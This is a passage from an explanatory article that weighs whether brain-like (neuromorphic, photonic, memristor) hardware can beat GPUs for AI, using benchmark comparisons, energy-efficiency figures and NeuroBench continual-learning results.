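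| Taichi | Recognising 1,623 handwritten characters | Strong baseline: no better than older conventional programs |
| Lightmatter's photonic processor | Running standard image, language and game-playing models | Strong baseline: slower and less efficient than an H100 |
| Great Sky's chip | Classifying and predicting events in fusion plasma | Standard benchmark: no published accuracy |
| Cortical Labs' CL1 | Playing Doom with the help of trained software | Standard benchmark: no published comparison with the software alone |

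In most of these cases, the device's makers have not run or published the comparison, which is different from the device failing the test. Several could do so with the hardware they already have.

### The case for hardware that learns differently

These tests may be unfair to brain-like hardware. Language models were developed with methods that suit GPUs, so testing a new chip by running one favors chips that resemble GPUs. Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" shows how such a standard can lead researchers to overlook a good idea for decades.

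*Bridging Brains and Machines* (Shankar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a survey by members of a computational neuroscience course at the University of Georgia. They argue that AGI may need abilities that brains have and today's models lack, such as lifelong learning and connecting language with movement and sensation. Brains learn by constantly adjusting their synapses, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that memristors, photonics and other devices could do the same at the brain's scale and efficiency.

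This argument is strongest for an AI that keeps learning separately from each user. GPUs run language models efficiently partly because many users share one set of weights. If each user's model learned different things, they could no longer share weights, and the GPU would lose this efficiency. A chip that stores and adjusts its weights in place would not have that problem. However, it would still need a separate copy of the weights for each user, and developers can already personalise a model efficiently by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest alone.

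Conventional chips may also stop improving. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts their minimum energy at around 100 femtojoules per operation and concludes that further progress will need new devices and materials. The exact minimum depends on what counts as an operation, since an 8-bit addition alone can take only 30 femtojoules. Efficiency historically rose by about 56% a year, doubling every 1.57 years, and Epoch AI's figure for recent AI chips is about 40% a year. If progress stalls, a new device will no longer have to catch up with chips that improve every year.

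The argument is weakest on learning. Shankar and colleagues list lifelong learning without forgetting as an unsolved problem, so the hardware would speed up a method that nobody has found. Etter writes that the brain's learning rule is still unknown and that backpropagation remains the best way to train artificial networks. Researchers have made progress with more brain-like rules. Under one such rule, the network sends back only the direction of each connection's influence, not its exact strength, and some networks trained this way have come close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet.

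NeuroBench includes a small test of continual learning. A network first learns 100 spoken words, then has to add new ones from a few examples without forgetting the old. On the new words, a conventional network averaged 79.6% accuracy and a spiking network 57.2%. The spiking network used 73 million additions per recording, while the conventional network used 7.9 million multiplications and additions. Based on Pan and colleagues' energy figures for each kind of operation, the spiking network's arithmetic would use about 2.2 microjoules and the conventional network's about 1.8. Yik and colleagues offer both networks only as starting points, and attribute much of the spiking network's lower accuracy to how they adapted its final layer.

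The case for brain-like hardware would become much stronger if a network running on it learned a long series of different tasks from few examples, remembered the old ones, and outperformed the best conventional method given the same data. Its developers would also have to show that running the same learning rule on GPUs costs far more, and that the gap widens as the network grows. If GPUs could run the rule just as cheaply, the discovery would be a better algorithm, which AI companies could use without buying new hardware.
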